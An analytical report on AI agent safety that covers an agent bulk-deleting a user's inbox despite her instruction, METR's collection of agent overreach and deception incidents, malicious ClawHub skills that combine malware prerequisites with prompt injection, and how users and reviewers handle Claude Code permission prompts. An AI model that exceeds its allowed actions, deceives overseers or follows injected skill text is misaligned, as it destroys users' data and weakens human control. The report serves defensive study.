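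The 4.4% is the share of rules that a control can enforce exactly, but an inexact control is often good enough. For example, if Claude Code required approval before every npm publish, a developer who releases once a month would lose little by answering, and she would know whether a release was due. Teams can also add their own checks, such as a scanner that searches for passwords. The model's unverified estimate is that extra code could check about half of the 870 rules.

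Most of the projects in the sample are small and recent, and the word search missed about a third of the security rules in the files that a practitioner read in full. On a second collection of files, the model's estimate was 25.1%, again with no human check. The exact share is uncertain, but it was a minority in both collections.

Yan accepts that "commit and push only when asked" has a matching software control, because Claude Code can require approval whenever the agent tries to run the command. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" has the same form, so it was one of the few kinds of instruction that software can enforce almost as written. But nothing in the chat showed her that no software was enforcing it. Yan finds the same problem in CLAUDE.md, where enforceable and unenforceable rules look alike and the developer gets no feedback on either.

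### How typical the case is

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, keeps a public collection of incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Mint (2026) reported that it held 44 incidents by May 2026, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) has the same total. Yue's case is rather different from the incidents the collection covers.

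METR took 18 of the 44 incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating it had found. Another 24 came from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. None came from an ordinary user's complaint. Since METR selected striking cases and didn't count how often agents behaved well, the total doesn't show how often such incidents happen. The large share from Anthropic may reflect how much that company discloses.

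METR's definition of overreach is also narrower, because it scores how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond its scope. Yue's case would qualify if her agent still had her instruction, as it later claimed, but not if compaction had removed it. The case also lacks the deception that METR found alongside overreach in 25 of the 44 incidents, since Yue's agent posted its commands in the chat as it ran them.

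METR believes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. Yue's experience shows that noticing a problem doesn't always let a user stop it. She saw the deletions as they were happening but couldn't stop them from her phone.

Other users have reported closer parallels. In July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had wiped a live database after he asked it for sample data to use in local testing. The project's test settings pointed to the live database, and the agent's clean-up command emptied a table there. Another user reported that an agent got a folder's location wrong and began deleting his home directory. OpenAI acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards. Destructive mistakes during routine work are evidently not limited to OpenClaw or to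 Yue, but these reports don't establish how common such mistakes are.

### The five questions, answered for Yue's inbox

1. What could it reach? It had the real inbox, several other mail accounts and the shell on the Mac mini. Its access to the inbox included deletion, which the task of making suggestions didn't require.

2. What did it do without asking? It searched the mail, decided what to keep and removed messages in bulk. Only the first two were part of the job.

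3. What checked it? Yue's sentence in the chat did, for as long as the model received it. The list of stop phrases was an enforced control, but it could only end a run and had no say over any single deletion.

4. Could anyone stop it or undo what it had done? Yue could stop it at the Mac mini. Recovery may have been easier than the headlines suggest, because the agent's comment was about trashing mail, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. It is unclear how many she got back.

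5. Who could change the setting? Yue could have narrowed the agent's access to the inbox at any time. The rule that the agent saved after the incident offers less security, because the agent wrote it in a memory file that it can also edit.

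## ClawHub and the skills that extend an agent

Yue wrote the instruction that her agent ignored, but OpenClaw users can also install instructions written by other people, in packages called skills. ClawHub, the project's public registry of skills, had fewer than 2,000 in January 2026, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills*. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, reports 67,453 on 31 May. A user can install a skill with a single command, and the agent then works from text written by a stranger and may run that person's code.

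### How a skill works

A skill is a folder that contains a text file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header giving the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold reference documents and scripts, which are small programs. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. OpenClaw uses a compatible version.

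Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains the process with a skill for working with PDF files. Its text reaches the model in stages:

1. When a session starts, the software adds the name and description of every installed skill to the system prompt, the general instructions that accompany each request to the model.
2. The user asks the agent to fill in a form. The model judges from the description that the PDF skill is relevant and requests the full SKILL.md, which then enters the context window.
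3. SKILL.md mentions a separate file about forms, so the model reads that too. For a different task, the file would have stayed on disk.
4. The model runs a script from the folder that extracts the form's fields. The result enters the context window, but the script itself doesn't have to.

This arrangement lets a user keep dozens of skills installed without taking up much space. But the model may run a script without reading it, and then it can't recognise even an obviously harmful command that it might otherwise refuse. Each skill's description also enters every conversation, even those that don't use the skill.

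A skill's scripts run as the agent's commands, with whatever access the agent has. Snyk (2026), a security company, points out that in OpenClaw this access includes stored passwords and keys, and the agent's lasting memory. By default, OpenClaw runs these scripts without a sandbox or an approval prompt.

A skill's header can list the programs and keys that the skill needs. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, the software uses this list only to decide whether to load the skill. The list doesn't stop the skill from using anything else. If the user stores a key for one skill, OpenClaw puts it in the environment of the host process for the whole run, where other programs that the agent starts may be able to read it.

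ClawHub's installer puts skills in the agent's workspace by default. A skill there takes precedence over a built-in one with the same name, so a download can replace part of OpenClaw. OpenClaw advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them.

### An email skill before and after installation

Himalaya is an email program operated by typed commands. Playbooks' *himalaya skill* shows the header of OpenClaw's skill for it, and the skill's folder holds three files and no scripts. In another skills directory, skills.sh's *himalaya* lists the prerequisites as the program itself, a configuration file and the login details for a mailbox.

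Suppose a user's agent has no access to her mail. She installs the program, enters her mail server and password, and installs the skill. The agent can now do several things it could not do before:

- It can list her messages, search them and read any of them.
- It can write new mail, reply and forward messages from her address.
- It can organise her mailbox.
- It can do the same in her other accounts, if she has configured them.

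Most of this authority comes from the program and the password. An agent with a shell could have used Himalaya without the skill if somebody had explained the commands. SKILL.md explains them, and its description leads the model to use the program whenever a request involves mail. The agent now also reads text from anyone who knows her address, which is how the attack on the daily mail summary described earlier begins.

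A user may only want a morning summary of her email, but the same setup lets the agent send mail. *Give Your Agent Its Own Email Address*, from Nous Research, recommends that users create a new mailbox for the agent and never give it access to their personal one. The company's Hermes agent includes a version of the email skill. This is good advice because it works even if the skill or the model does something it shouldn't, but it doesn't much help someone who wants the agent to sort her own inbox.

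Another publisher has put a copy of the skill on ClawHub under a different name. The copy's page, ClawHub's *Himalaya*, offers a prompt that the user can paste into OpenClaw to have the agent install it. The prompt instructs the agent to work only on this skill, but this is again a written instruction, not an enforced control. Nothing suggests that the copy is malicious, but anyone who installs it has to trust an extra publisher for something OpenClaw's own developers already provide.

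### How a skill can be risky without being malicious

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a technical report from Snyk (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), separates malicious skills from vulnerable ones. A malicious skill is one its developer wrote to harm users, while a vulnerable skill does what its developer promised but has a weakness that an attacker can exploit.

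The most common opening for attackers in their data is outside text, with 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetching web pages, posts or other third-party material. A skill that summarises a forum can work as advertised and still bring an attacker's post into the model's context. The category is broad, though. In *clawddocs* (2026), Snyk labelled a skill "Warn" partly because it reads OpenClaw's public documentation, which an attacker could exploit only by tampering with OpenClaw's own website.

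Some skills replace their own instructions. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offered a skill that checked the site every few hours for a new version of itself and downloaded it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that Moltbook's operator could use these updates to take over the agents of all 1.5 million users, though they don't accuse the operator of doing so. Reviewing such a skill before it is installed doesn't cover the instructions it downloads later.

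An honest author can also leave something out of a skill's description. A known OpenClaw maintainer published a skill for controlling Roku televisions. Koc and colleagues found that it could also accept commands through Telegram and a local connection, without clear control over who sent them. ClawHub labelled the skill suspicious because its description barely mentioned this. Another skill reuses a user's login to copy her meeting notes to local files. One scanner gave it the top risk score of 100, but it still got a clean verdict because its author had disclosed what it does.

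Some skills contain sensible limits that nothing enforces. One skill on ClawHub checks a computer's security by reading logs and settings across the system. Its instructions forbid the agent to send the data anywhere and require it to remove secrets from its report. ClawHub approved of both rules but noted that there is "no technical enforcement" of the removal. Secrets will therefore remain in the report if the model fails to follow that rule.

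In *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*, Hu, Shang and Zhang (2026) looked at the 15 publishers with the largest number of risky skills on ClawHub. Many were companies or organisations that were not acting maliciously. They had published many skills, and skills for automation and programming tend to need the kind of access that scanners flag.

### The malware campaign of early 2026

At the start of February, the security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

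The malicious skills looked professional and were presented as tools for tracking cryptocurrency wallets, summarising YouTube videos or reporting share prices. More than two dozen imitated the name of ClawHub's own installer. Each skill listed a helper program as a prerequisite, and that program was the malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent and which collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents. The Windows version could also record keystrokes.

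The harmful program was outside the skill's folder, and SKILL.md only gave directions for getting it, so a scanner that examined the bundled files could find nothing wrong with them. The instructions for Mac users were to paste a command into the terminal themselves. A sandbox or permission prompt around the agent does not apply to a command the user runs by hand.

The other six skills in Koi's count worked differently. Three offered a fake login tool. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market, but a hidden line gave an attacker access to the computer when the skill was used normally. The last posed as a weather tool and sent the contents of OpenClaw's configuration file, where users keep their keys, to an outside address.

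Nobody has published a reliable count of victims. Tencent gives 1,184 malicious skills, 247,693 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency, but doesn't explain where these figures come from. Its installation count is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues, who found that all the skills on ClawHub together had passed 150,000 installations after three months. Hu and colleagues could only count skills that were still listed, and the two sources may define an installation differently, but Tencent's count is still too doubtful to use as a measure of the damage.

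### What the audits counted

At least five other groups have examined ClawHub, with results from 0.3% to more than 30%. The results differ mostly because the groups counted different things. *ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, judged skills against a list of ten common risks in language-model software from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Hu and colleagues used ClawHub's own labels.

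| Audit | Date and sample | What it counted | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Early February 2026, all 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Malicious, with each finding checked by a researcher | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update | 16 February, more than 10,700 | Malicious | 824 | At most 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 5 February, 3,984, nearly all from ClawHub | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 76 | At least 1.9% |
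| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same sample | At least one critical issue, according to a scanner | 534 | 13.4% |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026, 2,556 | Likely malicious | 49 | 1.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | To 18 March, 26,502 | Suspicious or malicious, according to ClawHub's labels | Over 9,000 | Over 30% |
| Tencent | April, about 50,000 | Permissions, publishers and web addresses | No total for malicious skills | None |
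| Koc and colleagues | 31 May, 67,453 | Malicious, according to ClawHub's automated verdict | 206 | 0.3% |

ClawHavoc accounts for 335 of the skills behind Koi's 12%, and the other six make up about 0.2% of the registry. Many of the 335 were near copies whose names differed only in a few random characters at the end. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish, so an attacker could multiply listings with little effort. Because one group was behind almost all of the 12%, the figure is a poor guide to how many publishers were dishonest.

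It is also a poor estimate of a user's risk, which could be higher or lower. People search for a tool instead of picking one at random, and the attackers chose names that people search for. Someone looking for a YouTube summariser that week would have found dozens of malicious ones, while someone looking for an obscure programming tool might have found none.

The 76 skills (1.9%) that the Snyk team confirmed are a minimum, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues checked flagged skills by hand and didn't have time to check them all. Their figure therefore may not contradict Koi's, even though both teams worked on the same registry in the same week. Snyk's scanner found suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills. That is roughly what one would expect if the sample included most of the campaign, whose 335 skills would make up 8.4% of the sample. The two teams may well have examined much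 the same registry and differed in how much of it they confirmed.

The 1.9% in *ClawdPwned* does not confirm Snyk's figure, because one team counted skills it had verified by hand as malicious and the other counted skills it considered likely to be malicious. The 49 skills *ClawdPwned* counted include a shopping skill that collects full card details and makes purchases by itself. Any skill that buys things needs card details, so whether this one is malicious depends on where it sends them. The 49 also include a tool for manipulating votes on Reddit, which may harm other people more than the person who installs it.

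Snyk's blog post added to the confusion. Its headline refers to 1,467 malicious payloads, but according to the text, that is the number of skills with any security flaw, including careless handling of passwords. The number of confirmed malicious payloads is 76. The post also reports hardcoded passwords or keys in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, whereas the technical report gives 0.7%.

Snyk's claims about its scanner also call for caution. Its critical-level detectors caught 90 to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but the team had found those skills by checking what the scanner flagged, so this test can't show how many others the scanner missed. The detectors raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills at skills.sh, but Snyk says it had tuned them to avoid flagging popular, legitimate skills.

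Most of the skills counted in Hu and colleagues' figure of over 30% are ones that ClawHub labelled suspicious. A skill can get that label just for having broad access or a vague description. Of the more than 9,000 skills labelled suspicious, only about 600 had a label that named the specific risk.

Tencent did not publish a total for malicious skills, and its percentages don't match its sample of 50,000. It reports that 27,818 skills, or 74.6%, asked for network access, which implies a sample of about 37,300. Its findings about publishers are more useful. The 20 most prolific had released 5,422 skills between them, and one account had posted 955 in three months. That is more than ten a day, too many to write and test by hand, so much of the registry probably comes from templates. Skills made this way aren't necessarily malicious, but their publishers are unlikely to have examined each one.

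The 0.3% figure from Koc and colleagues covers only skills that were still public after months of removals, and it relies on an automated verdict. It therefore cannot show that the danger fell by a factor of 40 between February and May. Koc and colleagues deliberately avoid estimating how common malicious skills are.

### Why the scanners disagree

ClawHub runs several scanners on each skill, and the dataset from Koc and colleagues includes the results of three. The team works at the OpenClaw Foundation and at NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, so it has a stake in the subject, although the results are not very favourable to either organisation.

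| Scanner | What it examines | Skills it flagged | Flagged among the 206 that ClawHub called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus and reputation services | 5,225 (7.7%) | 150 |
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code, such as dangerous commands or exposed keys | 4,434 (6.6%) | 26 |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | What the instructions tell an agent to do and what access they need | 32,856 (48.7%) | 14 |

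At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the registry. In 81.9% of those cases, only one did. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry. For any two scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged. After Koc and colleagues corrected for chance agreement, no pair scored above 0.082 on a scale where 0 is the chance level and 1 is full agreement.

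The 10.4% overlap between static analysis and SkillSpector overstates their disagreement, because SkillSpector flagged more than seven times as many skills. Even if it had flagged every skill that static analysis did, the overlap would have been only 13.5%, and it flagged 79% of them. VirusTotal and static analysis are a better comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills, and their overlap was just 6.5%.

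SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 malicious skills. Koc and colleagues attribute this mainly to its focus on instructions, while malware tends to be in bundled code. But they also report that the other 192 skills had no SkillSpector result, which is a simpler explanation. The scanner flagged every malicious skill for which it produced a result, and the missing results don't show that it examined the others and judged them safe.

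Even so, the scanners check for different things, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong. Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry should combine several kinds of evidence. This is sound advice, but somebody still has to decide what to do when only one scanner flags a skill.

A user learns very little from the word "scanned", since each scanner had covered about 98% of the registry. The scan results don't give her an easy rule either. If she refused every skill that any scanner had flagged, she would lose more than half of ClawHub, including 15,273 skills with a clean final verdict. She would let through at least 192 of the 206 skills that ClawHub considered malicious if she refused only those that all three scanners had flagged, and 56 if she relied on VirusTotal alone.

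ClawHub's final verdict combines the scan results with information about the publisher and the skill's history. This helped in 50 of the 206 malicious cases, where no scanner had raised a flag. The 206 include a browser skill that openly advertised ways around anti-bot checks, which is not malware in the usual sense. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts. The published dataset contains no human labels to check them against, so the miss rate and false alarm rate are unknown.

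A scanner can also give a misleading grade based on accurate findings. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *openclaw-docs-audit* (2026) records a "Fail" for a skill partly because the skill's text contains OpenClaw's own installation command. The scanner correctly reported that this command downloads and runs a program from the internet, but many people install OpenClaw this way.

Hu and colleagues tried to predict ClawHub's labels from what a publisher submits, such as the description, documentation and code. They trained 12 standard classifiers on 11,010 skills, half of them suspicious. The best classifier was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It missed about 27% of the suspicious skills and flagged about 27% of the others. These results measure agreement with ClawHub's labels, which may be wrong. Its accuracy improved slightly when they removed the publisher's short summary, which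 they take as a sign that some risky skills have harmless-looking summaries.

### What ClawHub changed

Snyk reported that when the campaign began, ClawHub had no security review and no code signing, a way of proving who published a file and that nobody has altered it. Koi sent ClawHub a full list of the malicious skills it had found. On 5 February, Snyk could still install eight of the 76 skills it had confirmed as malicious from the registry, and the names of four of those were on Koi's list.

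In February ClawHub introduced automatic checks. Tencent describes four of them: a search for dangerous code patterns, a search for signs of prompt injection, a review by a language model, and a VirusTotal scan. Tencent says that obvious malware largely disappeared afterwards, but it also found a malicious-looking skill that had passed. The skill was presented as a way to restore data for distributed systems. Its code contained no harmful command, but it fetched data from a server in a form that could make the computer run whatever the server's owner chose. The server was offline by then, so Tencent simulated it to show how an attack would work. The script was named "poc", a common abbreviation for proof of concept, so it may have been another researcher's test.

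A skill's popularity was not a safe guide either. In March the security company Silverfort found that anyone could inflate a skill's download count without logging in. According to Tencent, Silverfort used this flaw to move a test skill to the top of the rankings, and OpenClaw agents that chose their own skills preferred those with the most downloads. An attacker could therefore reach users who had never looked at the registry.

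By September, ClawHub displayed an audit status for each skill. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* defines "Pass" as no visible issue above low risk. "Review" means that the user should read the findings, "Warn" means that there is a serious concern, and "Malicious" means that nobody should install the skill. A separate risk level shows how much power the skill has when it works as intended. This improves on a single label because a legitimate skill, such as one for publishing posts, can still have a great deal of access. The audits also check whether a skill's description matches its content, which would have helped with the Roku skill.

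ClawHub also added Tencent's scanner, A.I.G, as a source of supporting evidence. The scanner could not inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejected every skill that contained one until Tencent released a fix. Such a rule will block some harmless skills, but it doesn't require anyone to judge what the hidden code does.

Several weaknesses remain. OpenClaw hides low-confidence findings from the public audit page, and tells users that a "Pass" does not replace their own judgement. The audit covers the files that a publisher submits, so it can't check text or code that a skill downloads later. In Snyk's sample, 2.9% of ClawHub's skills and 21% of the malicious ones downloaded such content. None of the three scanners that Koc and colleagues compared fully observes a skill as it runs. The researchers consider a test run in a sandbox the most accurate check, but expensive for tens of thousands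 of skills.

OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* covers skills that are already published when a problem is found. Users can report a skill, and moderators can hide it or act against the publisher's account, but ClawHub does not repair other people's skills. Hiding a listing doesn't remove copies already installed, so Koi released a tool that checks installed skills against its list. Snyk found more malicious skills in a GitHub repository, where ClawHub's moderators have no power.

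### How ClawHub compares with npm

Programmers have long shared code through public registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Criminals attack these registries by publishing packages with misspelled names, taking over the accounts of trusted authors, or hiding harmful code in installation scripts. Snyk found misspelled names and malicious publishers on ClawHub too, where attackers used the setup section of SKILL.md instead of an installation script.

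Skills are arguably more dangerous than ordinary packages because a personal agent is often already logged in to its owner's mail and chat accounts, and it has a memory in which a skill can leave instructions for later sessions. Snyk gives a different reason, that ordinary packages run "in isolated contexts", but this overstates how isolated npm packages are. A package's installation script normally runs with the rights of the person installing it, and it can read her files and saved passwords without any help from an agent.

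A malicious package has to contain or fetch harmful code, whereas a skill can do harm through its written instructions. Of the malicious skills that Snyk confirmed, 91% combined harmful code with prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain that the injected text prepares the agent to accept a command it would otherwise question. They add that text alone can be enough, so an attacker doesn't need to know how to program.

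Older registries don't offer a complete solution. Koc and colleagues cite a study of PyPI in which malicious packages remained available from mirror sites after their discovery. They also cite a study of about 90,000 Amazon Alexa skills, whose developers could change how a skill behaved after Amazon had approved it. ClawHub's plan for signing skills, which it had not implemented by May, would help against altered files but not against a dishonest publisher, who can sign malware too.

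One advantage of skills over packages is that people can read them. Only about 20% of the skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset came with any files besides SKILL.md, and 10% came with code. Among clean skills, the median SKILL.md was 3,955 characters long, or roughly 650 words. The fake prerequisites in ClawHavoc were visible in such files. Even a reader who can't judge a technical command can notice that the instructions for a video-summarising tool tell her to install an unknown program first.

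### The five questions, answered for a ClawHub skill

These answers assume a skill from an outside publisher on an OpenClaw installation with default settings.

1. What can it reach? It can reach everything the agent can, including files, connected accounts and keys the user has stored for the run. Installing it often gives the agent a new account or program as well.

2. What does it do without asking? The model decides when to read the skill and follow it, and no prompt appears before a bundled script runs. An agent that is allowed to choose its own skills may also install one without being asked to.

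3. What checks it? ClawHub audits the submitted files and can refuse or hide a skill. After installation, the only limits specific to the skill are the sentences in SKILL.md, which are not an enforced control. *ClawdPwned* proposes a list of permissions for each skill and a confirmation before each action, and either could provide one if the software enforced it.

4. Can anyone stop it or undo what it has done? The user can disable a skill with one setting. She can't recall a password that malware has already sent, so Snyk advises people who have installed skills that handle keys or money to replace those credentials. It also advises checking the agent's memory files, because text that a skill has written there can outlast the skill.

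5. Who can change it? The publisher can release a new version, which arrives when the user updates her skills. If a skill loads its instructions from a website, whoever controls the site can change them at any time, without a new version or a new audit. The user can edit her own copy, and so can an agent with unrestricted access to her files.

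## Claude Code's permission prompts and what users did with them

Until August 2026, Claude Code's default was nearly the opposite of OpenClaw's. The agent could read files freely, but a person had to approve each shell command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative". At least in design, it is a counterexample to the claim that agents ship with few safeguards. How much it protected users depended on how they answered the prompts, and Anthropic has published more data on those answers than any other vendor covered here.

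### The default until August 2026

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a bug. The agent reads the relevant files, then requests permission to make an edit and, after that, to run the project's tests. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt for running tests shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and a question about whether to proceed. The developer can approve the command once, refuse it, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so this choice also approves later commands that begin with the same words. If she refuses, the agent stops unless she types a reason, which it receives before it continues working.

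According to the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a saved permission for file edits ends with the session, but one for a shell command does not. When the agent joins several commands in one line and the user chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code can save up to five rules at once.

Users who wanted fewer prompts could switch to a mode that accepts file edits inside the project but still asks about most commands. They could also write allow rules by hand, or start the program in bypass mode with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. In May, the only commands that Anthropic listed as still triggering a prompt in bypass mode were those that delete the whole disk or the user's home directory. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated machines that the agent can't damage. A dialog asks first-time users of the mode to accept responsibility for what the agent does.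 According to Anthropic's later documentation, the program records their acceptance and doesn't show the dialog again.

Many people used the flag on ordinary machines anyway, because with the default they couldn't start a large task and walk away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, describes users who accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

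### What users approved and what they switched off

Most of these figures come from Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 93% figure comes from its earlier engineering post about the automatic reviewer.

| What Anthropic measured | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | Before summer 2026 | 93% |
| Permission prompts that users approved | August 2026 | 97% |
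| Plans that users rejected | August 2026 | 39% |
| Active command-line users with a hand-made allow rule for the shell | June 2026 | 49.5% |
| Users who had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | August 2026 | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | August 2026 | 25% |

Between the two posts, refusals fell from seven in 100 prompts to three. One might have expected them to rise, because users were adding rules that allowed routine commands, which should have left a riskier mix of prompts, and the least cautious users were skipping prompts altogether. The fall is weak evidence of growing carelessness. Better models may have proposed fewer bad commands, or newer users may have been quicker to approve, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two rates the same way.

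Anthropic contrasts the 3% of prompts that users refuse with the 39% of plans they reject. A plan is the agent's written proposal for a task, presented before it changes any code. The contrast suggests that people read plans. But the option for rejecting one is "No, keep planning", so a rejection is often a request for a better draft, and there is no reason to expect developers to refuse commands as often as they reject plans.

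Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which it considers "essentially equivalent in practice". A developer who writes that rule probably wants the agent to run her Python scripts without asking. But the agent can write the script itself, so the rule allows anything a script can do. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a hand-made rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had given up control of the shell. If they are shares of those with a hand-made rule, about half of that group had, or roughly a quarter of all users.

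The 62% figure is less informative because it combines people who bypassed every prompt with people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless test command. The 25% figure is a share of sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. The 25% figure also means the 97% approval rate leaves out many of the sessions in which people had decided not to look at all.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of its 290 reports partly to how users handled approvals. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The 80 cases are 28% of the reports, close to the share of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode. However, the reports cover various agents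 and leave out sessions where nothing went wrong, so they can't show how much bypassing prompts adds to the risk.

### What experienced users did

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

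Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that the rise in interruptions indicates "some form of active monitoring", and that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

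The Decoder's reading is safer. Beginners could refuse a bad command at the permission prompt instead of interrupting, so their 5% interruption rate understates how much control they had. Experienced users went without prompts in many more sessions but interrupted in only four more turns per 100. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also have taken on harder tasks, which need more human input whether or not anyone is watching for danger.

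The most experienced users differ from beginners in other ways. The study's curves cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that much may have been inclined to trust it from the start.

Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that they were mostly directing the work. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The second was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. None of the five most common reasons was a dangerous action by the agent.

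*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in an independent survey of 203 developers. 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Interruption is also a poor safeguard against fast actions. The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds, and a command can delete a folder in less than a second. Watching the agent helps a user correct a wrong approach, but it doesn't hold a command back until she has seen it, as the permission prompt did.

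### The experiment with 1,053 testers

High approval rates can't show whether people would notice a dangerous command, so Anthropic tested this directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then ran the automatic reviewer on the same commands. It reports that the testers blocked 143 commands and the reviewer blocked 937. Six were blocked only by the tester and 800 only by the reviewer, so both blocked the same 137.

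| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. The 95% confidence interval for the testers' 13.6% runs from about 12% to 16%.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring approval from both the reviewer and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the reviewer missed. They caught 6, so the commands that got past the reviewer were probably harder for people to recognise too.

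Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed about the same. By then, the testers refused clearly dangerous commands barely more often than Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general.

This fall fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many requests. If the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, the accumulation of prompts is the likely explanation. Otherwise, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say in its post how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt.

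The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, when they had answered few prompts. Fatigue therefore isn't the main reason they did badly, even if it explains the whole decline after that. Fewer prompts might have kept them near 17%, but something else was needed to get them far above it.

Perhaps the testers had no reason to care. They were using someone else's test machine, so they risked none of their own files, and they may have reasonably assumed that the people running the study had protected it. A developer looking at her own company's database might be far more careful. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual, which would have raised the testers' score.

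Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in the post announcing the product change that the experiment supports, and that post also promotes the reviewer as a way to get more work done. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands or name the vendor, so outsiders can't repeat the test. It also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so readers can't judge how well they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

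These objections cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the ranking. If developers guarding their own work were four times as attentive as the testers, they would block about 54% of such commands, still well below the reviewer's 89%. But the experiment compares the reviewer with the average tester, not with someone who reads every prompt. Anthropic conceded in its engineering post that for a user who carefully approves each action, switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression".

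### Fatigue or justified trust

A 97% approval rate sounds alarming, but it is almost useless as a measure of attention. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are for dangerous commands, *m* the miss rate (the share of those that the user approves) and *f* the false alarm rate (the share of harmless ones that she refuses). Her approval rate is then

(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *dm*.

Suppose one prompt in 100 is for a dangerous command. A user who refuses every dangerous command and no harmless ones approves 99% of prompts, while a user who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. A few refusals for unrelated reasons would hide that difference of one percentage point.

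Dangerous actions are probably rare. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took on its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, which came from other companies' agents as well as coding tools, so the estimate is a rough guide at best. It still suggests that an attentive user would approve nearly everything.

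Justified trust should vary with the stakes, however, and the survey by Wu and colleagues gives only limited evidence that users' trust does. It covered 203 developers in August and September 2026, 79% of whom used Claude Code. Of all the developers surveyed, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Fewer did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) than for using the internet or connected tools (36%).

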